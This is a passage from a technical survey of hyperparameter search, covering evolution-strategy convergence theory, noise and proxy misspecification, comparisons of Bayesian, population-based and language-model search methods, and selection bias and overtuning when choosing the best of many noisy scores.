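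The guarantee applies equally to a poor local minimum. Gissler ran the search over ten settings on the Rastrigin function, a bowl covered in regular ripples. Some runs started 0.05 from the global minimum at the origin, and others started 0.05 from a local minimum near (1, 1, 0, …, 0), where the loss is about 2 higher. All had an initial step size of 0.01. Both groups converged at the predicted rate to the minimum they started near.

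Hansen suggests a wide initial step size, which lets a search look beyond the nearest minimum, but the theorem may not cover a step that large. Larger populations also help. *Convergence Properties of the (μ/μ_I, λ)-ES on the Rastrigin Function* (Omeradzic and Beyer, 2023) derives the population size needed to find that function's global minimum reliably, and the formula agrees well with experiments. It is specific to the Rastrigin function, though, and nobody knows in advance how many local minima a real tuning problem has.

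Several other gaps separate the 2026 theorem from the algorithm that developers use:

- It covers neither covariance adaptation nor the evolution path that CMA-ES uses to control σ.
- It requires a small c and a large D. The experiments used c = 0.2 and D = 50, where c = 1 and a D of about 1 are typical. Gissler expects the default values to converge as well, on numerical evidence.
- It doesn't say how small the initial step has to be. For ten settings and ten candidates, the proof's bound on the chance of a differing ranking in one generation exceeds 320 × σ^(1/8). That falls below one only when σ is under about 10⁻²⁰, although the actual runs succeeded from 0.01.

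A validation score also doesn't fit the smoothness condition well. Accuracy on 400 questions changes in steps of a quarter of a percentage point, so the theorem could apply at most to the average accuracy that the score estimates. A faulty score can also easily have its optimum at the edge of the allowed range, as with the company's brevity weight of w = 1, and the theorem doesn't normally cover an optimum there.

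### Budgets of a few hundred training runs

A search that starts one unit from the best learning rate on a base-10 logarithmic scale is off by a factor of ten. Cutting that distance tenfold leaves it off by about 26 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes. A practical search therefore needs only one or two tenfold reductions, whereas the theorems describe behaviour after an unlimited number.

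Under the step-size rule in Gissler's paper, the step size σ can't shrink by more than a factor of e^(−1/(2D)) per generation, because |Y|² is never negative. With damping D = 50, that is about 1 per cent. The distance to the optimum shrinks at the same long-run rate, so a tenfold reduction takes at least 230 generations, or 2,300 training runs with ten candidates in each generation. A budget of 300 runs allows only 30 generations, which at that rate would leave at least 74 per cent of the original distance. The large damping that the proof relies on is therefore a poor choice for a short search.

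Adding machines speeds up the search only up to a point. In *On the Interaction of Adaptive Population Control with Cumulative Step-Size Adaptation*, Omeradzic and Beyer (2024) analysed very large populations on the sphere function. Beyond some population size, the number of generations needed no longer depends on that size and grows with the square root of d, the number of settings. Their formula gives about 47 generations per tenfold reduction with nineteen settings, using a step-size rule that they found to behave consistently across population sizes. Loshchilov and Hutter's search also had nineteen settings but ran for only 33 generations.

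Despite these figures, short searches can be useful. A search can greatly improve a bad starting configuration in its first ten generations, and Loshchilov and Hutter had a usable result after 33. But the evidence for this is experimental, because a theorem about the limit does not bound the loss after 33 generations.

### The noise floor

Suppose each evaluation of f = |x|² has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Two candidates lie at distances 0.10 and 0.11 from the optimum, so their true losses are 0.0100 and 0.0121. The difference between their measured losses has a standard deviation of 0.0141, almost seven times the true gap, so the better candidate gets the better score only about 56 per cent of the time. Averaging k evaluations of each candidate divides this standard deviation by √k, so ranking them correctly 95 per cent of the time takes 123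 evaluations of each.

| Distances compared | True gap in loss | Correct order after one evaluation each | Evaluations of each for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 1.10 | 0.21 | almost always | 1 |
| 0.20 and 0.22 | 0.0084 | 72% | 8 |
| 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.0021 | 56% | 123 |
| 0.05 and 0.055 | 0.0005 | 51% | 1,964 |

The noise hardly matters far from the optimum. Closer in, each halving of the distance multiplies the evaluations needed to rank candidates reliably by sixteen. A search with a fixed number of evaluations per candidate therefore progresses quickly at first, then stalls at a distance from the optimum called the noise floor, because its rankings have become nearly random.

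The mathematics company would reach this point early. If two assistants' true accuracies differ by one percentage point and each is tested on a separate set of 400 questions, the better one scores higher about 64 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent would take about 8,700 questions per assistant. If the company also returns the best-scoring candidate instead of the final mean, selection bias adds to the problem.

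Whether an evolution strategy can converge depends on how the noise changes near the optimum. *Noisy Optimization* (2014) examines when a fixed number of repetitions is enough, which requires the noise to fade quickly as the search approaches the optimum. Sampling error in an accuracy score doesn't fade unless the accuracy approaches 0 or 100 per cent, so it is closer to additive noise, which is equally strong everywhere.

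With additive noise, the number of repetitions has to keep growing. *Noisy optimization convergence rates* (Morales, Liu and Teytaud, 2013) proves that an ES converges if the repetitions increase exponentially with the generation number, or as a suitable power of 1/σ. But the convergence is no longer linear. The logarithm of the distance to the optimum falls in proportion to the logarithm of the number of evaluations, so each further digit of precision multiplies the number of evaluations needed by a constant factor.

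*Evolution Strategies with Additive Noise* (Astete-Morales, Cauwet and Teytaud, 2015) proves a limit on how fast an ES can converge when its step size shrinks along with its distance to the optimum. After n evaluations, the expected gap between the true loss at the search's recommended point and the loss at the optimum cannot be guaranteed to shrink faster than 1/√n, even on sphere functions. At that rate, cutting the gap tenfold takes a hundred times as many evaluations. The loss on the sphere function is the square of the distance to the optimum, so cutting the distance tenfold takes ten thousand times as many, the same fourth-power law as in the table.

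Some other methods achieve 1/n by deliberately sampling far from the optimum. Suppose the centre is 0.1 from the optimum of x² in one dimension, and the method evaluates one unit to either side. The two losses differ by 0.4, which is 28 times the standard deviation of the difference, so a single pair is enough to tell which way to move. An ES near the optimum instead compares points that are close together, where the true differences are smallest. Sampling far away requires f to keep roughly the same shape over the whole distance. The bound also depends on the step size shrinking with the distance to the optimum. Experiments usually show this, but researchers have proved it for only a few strategies.

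In practice a developer has to decide how many times to repeat each evaluation. Dinu, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise*, derived a lower bound on the expected improvement from one generation of a modified CMA-ES, and then chose the k that gives the largest guaranteed improvement per evaluation:

k = 2a / b

Here a is proportional to the variance of the noise and inversely proportional to the number of candidates, while b increases with the steepness of f. Near the optimum, f flattens, so b falls and k rises. b can eventually become negative. The bound then doesn't guarantee improvement for any k, so the program keeps the previous value of k. On a set of test functions, the method found near-optimal points more often than other ways of handling noise. However, it weights candidates by the size of their score differences,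 which makes it more sensitive to outliers than weighting by rank. The bound covers one generation at a time and doesn't establish convergence.

Using a larger population is an alternative to repeating evaluations. In simulations of a strategy that keeps μ points and adds one candidate at a time, *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) found that strong noise slowed small populations by several orders of magnitude. The slowdown largely disappeared in larger populations, and the best population size increased with the noise. In CMA-ES, however, a larger population slows the adaptation of the step size σ, because the default damping grows with the square root of the number of parents (Omeradzic and Beyer, 2024).

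### Converging to the proxy's optimum

In all these theorems, x* is the optimum of the function that the search evaluates, or of that function's average if the evaluations are noisy. If the proxy score contains a systematic error, a convergence proof guarantees only that the search reaches the proxy's optimum, which may differ from the optimum of the true objective.

Suppose a company tunes one setting, x, starting at 0. The true loss is (x − 2)², so the best value is 2. The proxy loss is (x − 3)², so the search moves toward 3. There is no noise, and the distance to 3 shrinks by 10% each generation, so after t generations x = 3 − 3 × 0.9^t.

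| Generation | x | Proxy loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 9.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 3.14 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.09 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 2.87 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 2.98 | 0.0002 | 0.97 |

The true loss falls almost to zero near generation 10 and then climbs towards 1, so everything after that point is over-optimisation. Up to x = 2, the proxy loss and the true loss both fall as x increases. Between 2 and 3, they rank every pair of candidates in opposite order. The proxy record doesn't show this change, because the proxy loss falls smoothly from 1.35 to 1.09 to 0.89 in generations 9 to 11.

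A faster rate makes this worse if the number of generations is fixed. Suppose the company runs twenty. A slower search, with a factor of 0.95, ends at x = 1.92 with a true loss of about 0.006, while the faster one ends with a true loss of 0.40. If they ran indefinitely, both would converge to a true loss of 1, which is determined by the distance between the two optima, not by the convergence rate.

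Whether the search helps also depends on where it starts. Starting from 0, it still lowers the true loss from 4 to 1. If an experienced developer had already set x to 2 by hand, the same search would raise the true loss from the first generation, reaching 0.42 after ten. With more than one setting, the path from the start to the proxy's optimum usually misses the true optimum, so even stopping at the best moment would leave some loss.

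Reducing noise can have the same effect as a faster convergence rate. If the evaluations in this example were noisy, repeating them would correct some of the wrong rankings and bring the search closer to 3. Once x had passed 2, each of those corrections would tend to increase the true loss.

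## Bayesian, population-based and language-model search compared

An evolution strategy uses the results of each generation to update its sampling distribution, then discards them. Other search methods keep more of their history, or none of it. The history a method keeps determines how it picks the next configuration and how much it can learn from a few dozen training runs.

### Random search

Random search draws each configuration independently from a fixed distribution, usually uniform over the allowed ranges, and keeps only the best one found so far. It is the standard baseline because a method that can't beat it has gained nothing from using earlier results.

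Random search has the simplest guarantee. Each draw has a 95 per cent chance of missing the best 5 per cent of the space, so the chance that 60 draws all miss it is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent. Sixty draws therefore have a 95 per cent chance of including a configuration from the top 5 per cent, whatever the number of settings or the shape of the score. Reaching the top 1 per cent with the same confidence takes 299 draws.

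The top 5 per cent of the space may not be very good, though, because the space depends on the ranges the developers chose. With 14 settings, the configurations in the middle half of every range make up one part in 16,384 of the space. If the good configurations fill a region that small, sixty random trials will almost certainly miss it. Noise can also make the search discard a good configuration among the sixty, because it keeps whichever one scored best.

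### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation stores every configuration and its score, and fits a surrogate to them, which is a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried configuration and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function combines the predicted score and its uncertainty into one number, and the program trains the configuration with the highest number. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, call Bayesian optimisation the standard tool when each evaluation is expensive.

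The classic surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations have similar scores. A function called the kernel defines how similar two configurations are. Predictions become more uncertain farther from the configurations the search has tried.

Suppose the mathematics company's incumbent scores 0.74. The surrogate predicts 0.75 for configuration A, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.70 for configuration B, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Expected improvement, a common acquisition function, is the average amount by which a configuration would beat the incumbent, counting failures as zero. Expected improvement is 0.011 for A and 0.016 for B, so the program trains B, even though B will probably score below the incumbent.

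Two popular variants replace the Gaussian process:

- The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) splits the record into a good group, such as the best tenth, and the rest. It fits one probability density to each group and proposes a configuration that is much more likely under the first than under the second. Only the split depends on the scores, so TPE, like a rank-based ES, is unaffected by an increasing transformation of the score.
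- SMAC fits a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that each learn from a different sample of the record. The trees' average is the prediction, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty. Trees handle categories and irrelevant settings more naturally than a Gaussian process does.

The best-known guarantee is for Gaussian processes. The regret of a trial is the gap between the best possible score and the true score of the configuration tried. In 2010, Srinivas and colleagues analysed an acquisition function that adds a multiple √β of the standard deviation to the predicted score. They proved that, with high probability, the total regret after T trials is at most of order

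√(T × β × γ)

Here β grows slowly with T, and γ is the most information about the function that T noisy evaluations can provide, given the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, γ grows no faster than (log T)^(d+1), where d is the number of settings. The average regret per trial therefore falls to zero at a rate of 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

The logarithmic factors in the bound are enormous at realistic budgets. With 19 settings and 300 trials, (log 300)²⁰ is about 10¹⁵, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. The theorem also assumes a suitable kernel, whereas real programs estimate the kernel's parameters as they run. Bull showed in 2011 that expected improvement may never find the optimum when these parameters are estimated in standard ways. TPE and SMAC have no well-established regret bound, although the original SMAC mixes in random configurations and so keeps random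 search's guarantee, but at a slower rate.

### Successive halving and Hyperband

The methods so far train every configuration to the end. Successive halving saves computation by stopping the weak ones early. Suppose the company starts 81 configurations and gives each 1/81 of a full training run. It keeps the best third, triples their training, and repeats, so the number of configurations falls from 81 to 27, 9, 3 and 1. Each of the five rounds uses as much computation as one full run, so the company can compare 81 configurations with the computation of five full runs.

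Successive halving works if the rankings settle early. Two configurations can no longer swap places once each score is less than half the gap between their final scores away from its own final value. If every round lasts that long, successive halving keeps the best configuration, but nobody knows the required length in advance.

Hyperband guards against misleading early scores by running successive halving several times, varying the number of configurations and how much training each gets at the start. In this example, one run starts 81 configurations with very little training, others start fewer configurations with more, and the last trains five configurations in full, which is random search. The five runs use about the same amount of compute, so Hyperband needs at most about five times as much compute as random search to match it, even if the early scores are worthless. Hyperband proposes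 configurations at random and uses stored scores only to decide which to continue. A variant called BOHB adds a surrogate similar to TPE's to make the proposals.

### Population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) trains many models at once and changes their settings during training. It stores the current models, settings and latest scores. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger et al., 2025) describes the usual version. At fixed intervals, the program ranks the models and replaces the worst quarter with copies of the best quarter, including their trained parameters. It then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.25 and resumes training. The result is one trained model and the schedule of settings that produced it, rather than a configuration developers can simply reuse.

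The selection rule can also use the size of the scores. In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), the chance of copying a model is proportional to e^F, where F is its score. If two models have accuracies of 0.74 and 0.58, the first is 1.17 times as likely to be copied. If the same accuracies are entered as percentages, 74 and 58, it is about nine million times as likely.

Population-based training (PBT) favours short-term gains because it picks winners by their scores at the end of each interval. Lowering the learning rate often raises the score at once, since the model settles into the nearest good solution, but it also makes a better solution harder to reach later. Models with high learning rates therefore tend to lose the next comparison and be replaced.

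Doulazmi and colleagues measured the effect on five simulated robots, using 32 models per population and seven random seeds. Their random search also trained 32 models but never copied any. The table gives average rewards that exclude the most extreme seeds.

| Task | Random search, 50M steps | PBT, 50M steps | Random search, 1B steps | PBT, 1B steps | Multiple-frequency PBT, 1B steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
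| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

PBT led on three tasks after 50 million steps but trailed on four after a billion. Premature changes to the settings were only part of the cause. When the researchers froze the settings and allowed only copying, PBT could still fall behind independent runs, because repeated copying left the population with near-identical models. PB2, a variant that chooses settings by Bayesian optimisation and has a performance guarantee, also fell behind random search in the long run because it still compared models too early.

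Longer intervals between comparisons helped, and most of the slower versions of PBT beat random search, but the best interval varied by task. Multiple-frequency PBT therefore splits the population into four groups, which compare models every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. A fast group can adopt both parameters and settings from a slower group, but a slow group takes only parameters from a faster one, which protects it from settings that help only briefly. This version did best on all five tasks. However, the experiment had no independent test, because the reported reward is the same one the program used to select models.

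Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) kept a separate test set in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained populations of eight language models by reinforcement learning and compared them with eight independent runs that all used the same fixed configuration. To limit the damage from noisy scores, their program replaces a model only when it trails the best by a wide margin. The table gives test accuracy on logic puzzles late in training, for runs started from a carefully tuned configuration and from a poor one.

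| Method | Tuned start, average | Tuned start, best by validation | Poor start, average | Poor start, best by validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| Copying only | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Copying and changing settings | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

PBT recovered from the poor starting configuration. With the tuned start, it improved the average model by about two points, but developers usually release only one model, and the model with the best validation score gained only 0.1 points. These runs don't settle the question of short-sightedness either, because the independent runs never varied their configuration. The comparison therefore lacks random search, which overtook PBT on the robots.

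### When short or small runs predict the final ranking

A score from a short run has all the errors of a final score, and it can also rank candidates differently from the final score. More validation questions don't remove this ranking error, so it acts as additional misspecification. Replacing a large model with a small one adds a similar error.

Early scores can mislead when tuning learning-rate warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, because a longer warmup can worsen early performance but improve later performance. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) used runs of up to 20,000 or 32,000 steps to choose a warmup for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. Reusing the warmup that performed best in the short runs did worse than fitting a formula for the loss to three short runs and extrapolating it.

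*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The researchers varied the learning rate and β in five Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They compared rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

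Short runs were informative enough to discard weak configurations but not to pick a winner reliably. After about 30 per cent of training, the correlation between their results and the final ranking was between 0.85 and 0.90 for the three smallest models, 0.76 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.63 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The correlation was lowest for the largest model, where saving compute matters most.

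Small models were a much worse guide. On chat benchmarks, nine shared configurations ranked similarly across the two smallest models and across the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72. When scores were averaged across all the benchmarks, the best configuration at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine at 4 billion. Choosing by the 4-billion-parameter model's own scores at 30 per cent of training found the best one.

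Noise is a possible explanation, since each configuration had only one training run. At 0.6 billion parameters, two judge models gave different rankings, with a correlation of −0.27. But their rankings were close at 1.7 billion (0.90) and 4 billion (0.98), so unreliable judging doesn't explain the reversal between those two sizes.

*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, a correlation of 0.90 between the rankings of configurations on models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. However, it tested only five configurations. A correlation of 0.90 means that one neighbouring pair swapped places, and a random ranking would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time. Learning rates above 0.000005 could also look good on the small model but cause overfitting in the large one, so a search on the small model may favour values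 that transfer badly.

Results from small training runs can carry over well to larger models when developers compare something other than training settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 23 training datasets using a 125-million-parameter model. At a normal learning rate, the ranking disagreed badly with that of a tuned 1-billion-parameter model, and a slight change in learning rate could reverse the order of two datasets. At a very low learning rate, the correlation between the two models' rankings rose above 0.95, but a search meant to choose the learning rate can't use this fix.

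Mahadik and colleagues also found that a quick-to-compute score can fail to identify a good configuration even at full model size and training length. On average, the configuration with the lowest validation loss was about halfway or more from the best to the worst on the benchmarks. At 0.6 billion parameters, it was the worst on the chat benchmarks.

They then compared search methods in simulations based on their results. With a generous budget, TPE, BOHB and an asynchronous form of successive halving usually beat random search by a small margin. CQR, a surrogate method that trains every configuration to the end, gave the most consistent gains. With a budget of about two full runs, no method differed detectably from random search, because the budget ran out before the methods had enough results to learn from.

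### Nine methods on one small language model

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution strategies, Bayesian methods and language models on the same task. The inner loop trained a language model of about 50 million parameters for five minutes on one GPU. The score was validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of validation text, so lower is better. The outer loop searched over 14 settings, including the model's depth, batch sizes and several learning rates. A program extracted the settings from the training script, and the researchers chose their ranges.

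Each method had 24 hours of training time and three random seeds, and started from a configuration that scored about 0.991. Configurations that ran out of memory received a score of 100. The language models took part in several ways:

- In LLAMBO, a language model replaces the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation. The researchers tested two implementations.
- One agent reads the trial history and proposes values for the 14 settings.
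- Another agent rewrites the training script, which gives it a larger search space and more ways to game the metric.
- Centaur, the researchers' own hybrid, runs CMA-ES but lets a language model override about 30 per cent of its proposals. The language model receives the mean, step size and covariance matrix, along with the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. CMA-ES then updates on every result, including those of the overrides.

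| Method | Mean best score | Standard deviation | Out of memory | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% | 340 |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% | 334 |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.9766 | 0.0008 | 13% | 333 |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% | 317 |
| Code-editing agent, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% | 302 |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% | 431 |
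| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% | 336 |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% | 324 |
| LLAMBO, as in its paper | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% | 496 |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% | 568 |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% | 629 |
| Settings-only agent, Qwen3.5 27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% | 289 |

Three seeds are enough to separate the top of this table from the bottom, but not to rank the leaders. TPE beat random search by 0.0105, about five times the standard error of the difference. It led CMA-ES by 0.0017, or about 0.6 standard errors. Centaur with Opus 4.6 led TPE by 0.0029, or about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive at most with three runs on each side. Centaur with the 0.8-billion model beat TPE by 0.0002, a tenth of TPE's standard deviation.

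Among the leading methods, CMA-ES varied the most across seeds, from 0.9741 at best to 0.9829 at worst. That gap is as large as the one between the averages of CMA-ES and random search, so a single run of CMA-ES could have produced either a very good or a mediocre configuration.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding memory failures mattered more than exploring widely, but the table only partly supports this. A failed trial took less than 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 full runs, compared with about 280 for TPE. TPE's advantage must therefore have come mostly from the settings it chose for its successful runs. The settings-only agent almost never ran out of memory, but it stayed close to the starting configuration and so barely improved on it. SMAC failed in more than a third of its trials and still performed nearly as well as TPE.

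The penalty of 100 would have been a problem for an ordinary Gaussian process, which the comparison didn't include. If 16 per cent of trials score 100 and the rest score about 1, the scores have a standard deviation of about 36. Standardising them would shrink a difference of 0.01 between two good configurations to about 0.0003, and the Gaussian process would mostly model which configurations crash.

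It isn't clear how much the language model's knowledge contributed to Centaur. In one override, the model changed a batch size of 61 to 64 and chose an attention pattern that saves memory, and both choices reflect knowledge that CMA-ES lacks. But in the one seed examined closely, the language model made 32 per cent of the proposals and found 25 per cent of the improvements, so its proposals succeeded slightly less often than those of CMA-ES. The 0.8-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models also did equally well. None of the nine methods used random overrides in place of the model's, which would have shown whether occasional disruption is enough.

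When the 27-billion-parameter language model made 80 per cent of the proposals, the score worsened to 0.9902, behind random search. The best share of proposals was 10 per cent for the small model and 50 per cent for the larger one, but these tests used only two seeds.

All these scores come from the validation measure that the searches were minimising, so they show how well each method improved the proxy score. They do not show whether a method's lead would hold on a held-out set or whether any method overtuned. Every trial lasted five minutes, so the winning settings may not suit a longer run.

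### Later comparisons with newer models

Language models did no better as pure optimisers in *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), where three models that proposed points directly all performed worse than CMA-ES and Centaur on a set of test functions with five inputs.

Centaur lost its advantage over classical methods in tests by Brunzema and colleagues, who used Claude Opus 4.8, ten seeds, and a mix of test functions, simulated chemical reactions and neural-network tuning. It did worse than Ax, a standard Bayesian optimisation package, on all 11 tasks where both ran, and worse than evenly spread quasi-random points on two of the three tuning tasks. They suggest that Centaur adapts slowly because it begins with CMA-ES steps and calls the language model only at a fixed rate.

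Sara, a hybrid method tested by its own developers, lets a language-model agent control a Gaussian-process surrogate. The agent can request proposals, inspect predictions, narrow the search ranges or override the surrogate. Sara's median result was better than Ax's on all 12 tasks with GPT-5.5 and on ten with Opus 4.8. A description of the problem helped Sara start in a promising region, and the surrogate then refined the search.

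Some of that success may come from the agent's familiarity with the tests. When the researchers removed the surrogate, the agent recognised standard test functions from their values, despite new names and shifted optima. They therefore added random functions that no model could have memorised, and the surrogate gave a clear advantage on these. But they drew those functions from a Gaussian process, which exactly matches the surrogate's assumptions.

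Language models have outperformed other search methods when trials are very few. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave each method five trials on each of 30 research projects, with about a tenth of the normal training. On its scale, 0 matches the starting configuration and 1 matches the project's published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 0.31, against 0.02 for a version of BOHB, −0.03 for random search and −0.11 for TPE.

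This comparison favours the agents in several ways. They received training logs and a description of the task, while the classical methods received only configurations and scores. Five trials give TPE almost nothing to learn from, as in Mahadik and colleagues' smallest budget. The benchmark scores the last trial instead of the best one, which penalises random search for a final draw that a user would discard. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 ran once per task, whereas the classical methods had three seeds.

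The agents did use the results of earlier trials, however. When Huai and colleagues withheld these results from Qwen3-32B, its average fell from 0.15 to 0.05. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect over 200 trials of code editing. Agents that shared a record of past trials improved the score by 0.73 per cent, compared with 0.33 per cent for agents without it.

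## Selecting the best of many noisy scores

The candidate that a search selects may have scored highest because it was good, lucky, or both, so its score is probably too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that in any decision made by comparing estimates, the chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

### The winner's score and its true value

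A simple model without misspecification gives the size of the effect. Suppose a search tries n configurations. Their true values u are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_u, and each score is s = u + ε, where the noise ε is independent and normal with standard deviation σ_ε. The scores then have variance σ_u² + σ_ε². If a_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the winner's expected score is

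a_n × √(σ_u² + σ_ε²)

For normal variables, the expected true value of a configuration with score s is a fixed fraction of s:

E[u | s] = s × σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_ε²)

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. Since the search chooses by score alone, the same fraction applies to the winner, whose expected true value is

a_n × σ_u² / √(σ_u² + σ_ε²)

With both standard deviations equal to 1 and 100 configurations, a_n is 2.51. The winner's expected score is 3.55 and its expected true value is 1.77, so half of its expected score comes from noise.

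| Configurations | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best one tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Running more trials increases the overestimate, but in this model it also increases the winner's true value on average. Each tenfold increase in trials adds less true value than the one before.

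Suppose the mathematics company's assistants have true accuracies that vary around 80 per cent with a standard deviation of two points. Suppose also that each assistant answers its own 400 questions, which adds noise of about two points. The top scorer among 100 assistants will score about 87 per cent, but its true accuracy will be about 83.5 per cent.

A single run can still replace a good incumbent with a worse one. Given two scores, the difference between the true values is normally distributed, with a mean of half the score gap and a standard deviation of 1. If a new incumbent scores 0.5 higher than the old one, its true value is therefore 0.25 higher on average, but it is lower 40 per cent of the time.

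The company can also use the model to decide how to divide its budget. Evaluating each configuration four times halves the noise, so the winner of 25 configurations evaluated this way has an expected true value of 1.76, almost the same as the winner of 100 configurations evaluated once each. But if training costs far more than evaluation, the company can afford four times as many questions for all 100 configurations, which raises the winner's expected true value to 2.24.

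More trials can make the result worse if some configurations have noisier scores than others. Suppose 90% of configurations have no noise and true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 10% are unstable, perhaps because of a high learning rate, and each has a true value of −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 3. After a thousand trials, the best stable configuration scores about 3.2 and the best of the hundred unstable ones scores about 6.5. The search therefore almost always returns a configuration worse than the average stable one. After five trials, it would probably have returned a decent one.

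### How much the choice depends on the noise

Real searches don't have normally distributed true values, and their later trials depend on earlier results. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a bound that applies however the choice is made:

|E[s_T − u_T]| ≤ σ × √(2 × I(T; s))

Here T is the chosen configuration, the true values are fixed, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The theorem also covers noise that isn't normal, as long as its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. I(T; s), the mutual information between the choice and the noisy scores, measures how much the choice would vary if the developers repeated the process with new data.

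If the scores alone determine the choice, the mutual information equals the entropy of T, which is at most the logarithm of the number of configurations. For 100 equally good configurations, the bound is 3.03σ and the actual bias is 2.51σ. The bound is looser when there are fewer configurations. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* considers options whose true values are all zero and gives an overestimate of about 0.85 standard deviations for the best of three and about 2 for the best of 30. The corresponding bounds are 1.48 and 2.61.

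The bound is much lower if one configuration clearly leads. If the same configuration would win 95 per cent of repetitions and the other 99 would share the rest equally, the entropy is only 0.43 and the bound falls to 0.93σ. The bias from a hundred trials can therefore depend heavily on how closely matched the configurations are.

Developers also tend to undercount their trials. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) points out that trying several ways of preparing the data by hand is also tuning, though many people neither report nor correct for it. *GeNeX* (2026) also counts the saved versions of a model within one training run. If the company saves 20 versions per run and keeps the best, 100 runs produce 2,000 scores to choose from, and the largest possible value of the bound rises from 3.03σ to 3.90σ. The real increase is probably smaller, because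 versions from the same run resemble each other.

Russo and Zou also show that choosing at random among the top scores reduces the bias in the reported score. For the top ten of 100, their bound on the bias falls to 2.15σ. But this doesn't improve the choice. In the normal model, a random pick from the top ten has an expected true value of about 1.2, compared with 1.77 for the top scorer.

### Measures of overtuning

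A biased score does no harm if the search still picks the right configuration. Schneider and colleagues therefore define separate measures for the bias and for the quality of the choice. With higher scores counting as better, they are:

- **Overtuning**: the true value of the best incumbent so far minus that of the current incumbent.
- **Relative overtuning**: overtuning divided by the largest true improvement over the first configuration that any incumbent achieved.
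- **Meta-overfitting**: the current incumbent's score minus its true value.
- **Test regret**: the true value of the best configuration tried so far, whether or not it was ever the incumbent, minus that of the current incumbent.

Suppose the company's search runs for five trials:

| Trial | Validation accuracy | True accuracy | Becomes the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 72% | yes |
| 2 | 78% | 77% | yes |
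| 3 | 76% | 79% | no |
| 4 | 81% | 75% | yes |
| 5 | 80% | 76% | no |

The search returns trial 4. Its overtuning is two points, because its true accuracy is two points below the 77 per cent of trial 2, an earlier incumbent. Trial 2 was five points better than trial 1, so relative overtuning is 2/5, or 0.4. Meta-overfitting is six points and test regret is four. If trial 4 had a true accuracy of 71 per cent, relative overtuning would be 1.2. Schneider and colleagues call values above 1 severe, because the search has then ended below its starting point.

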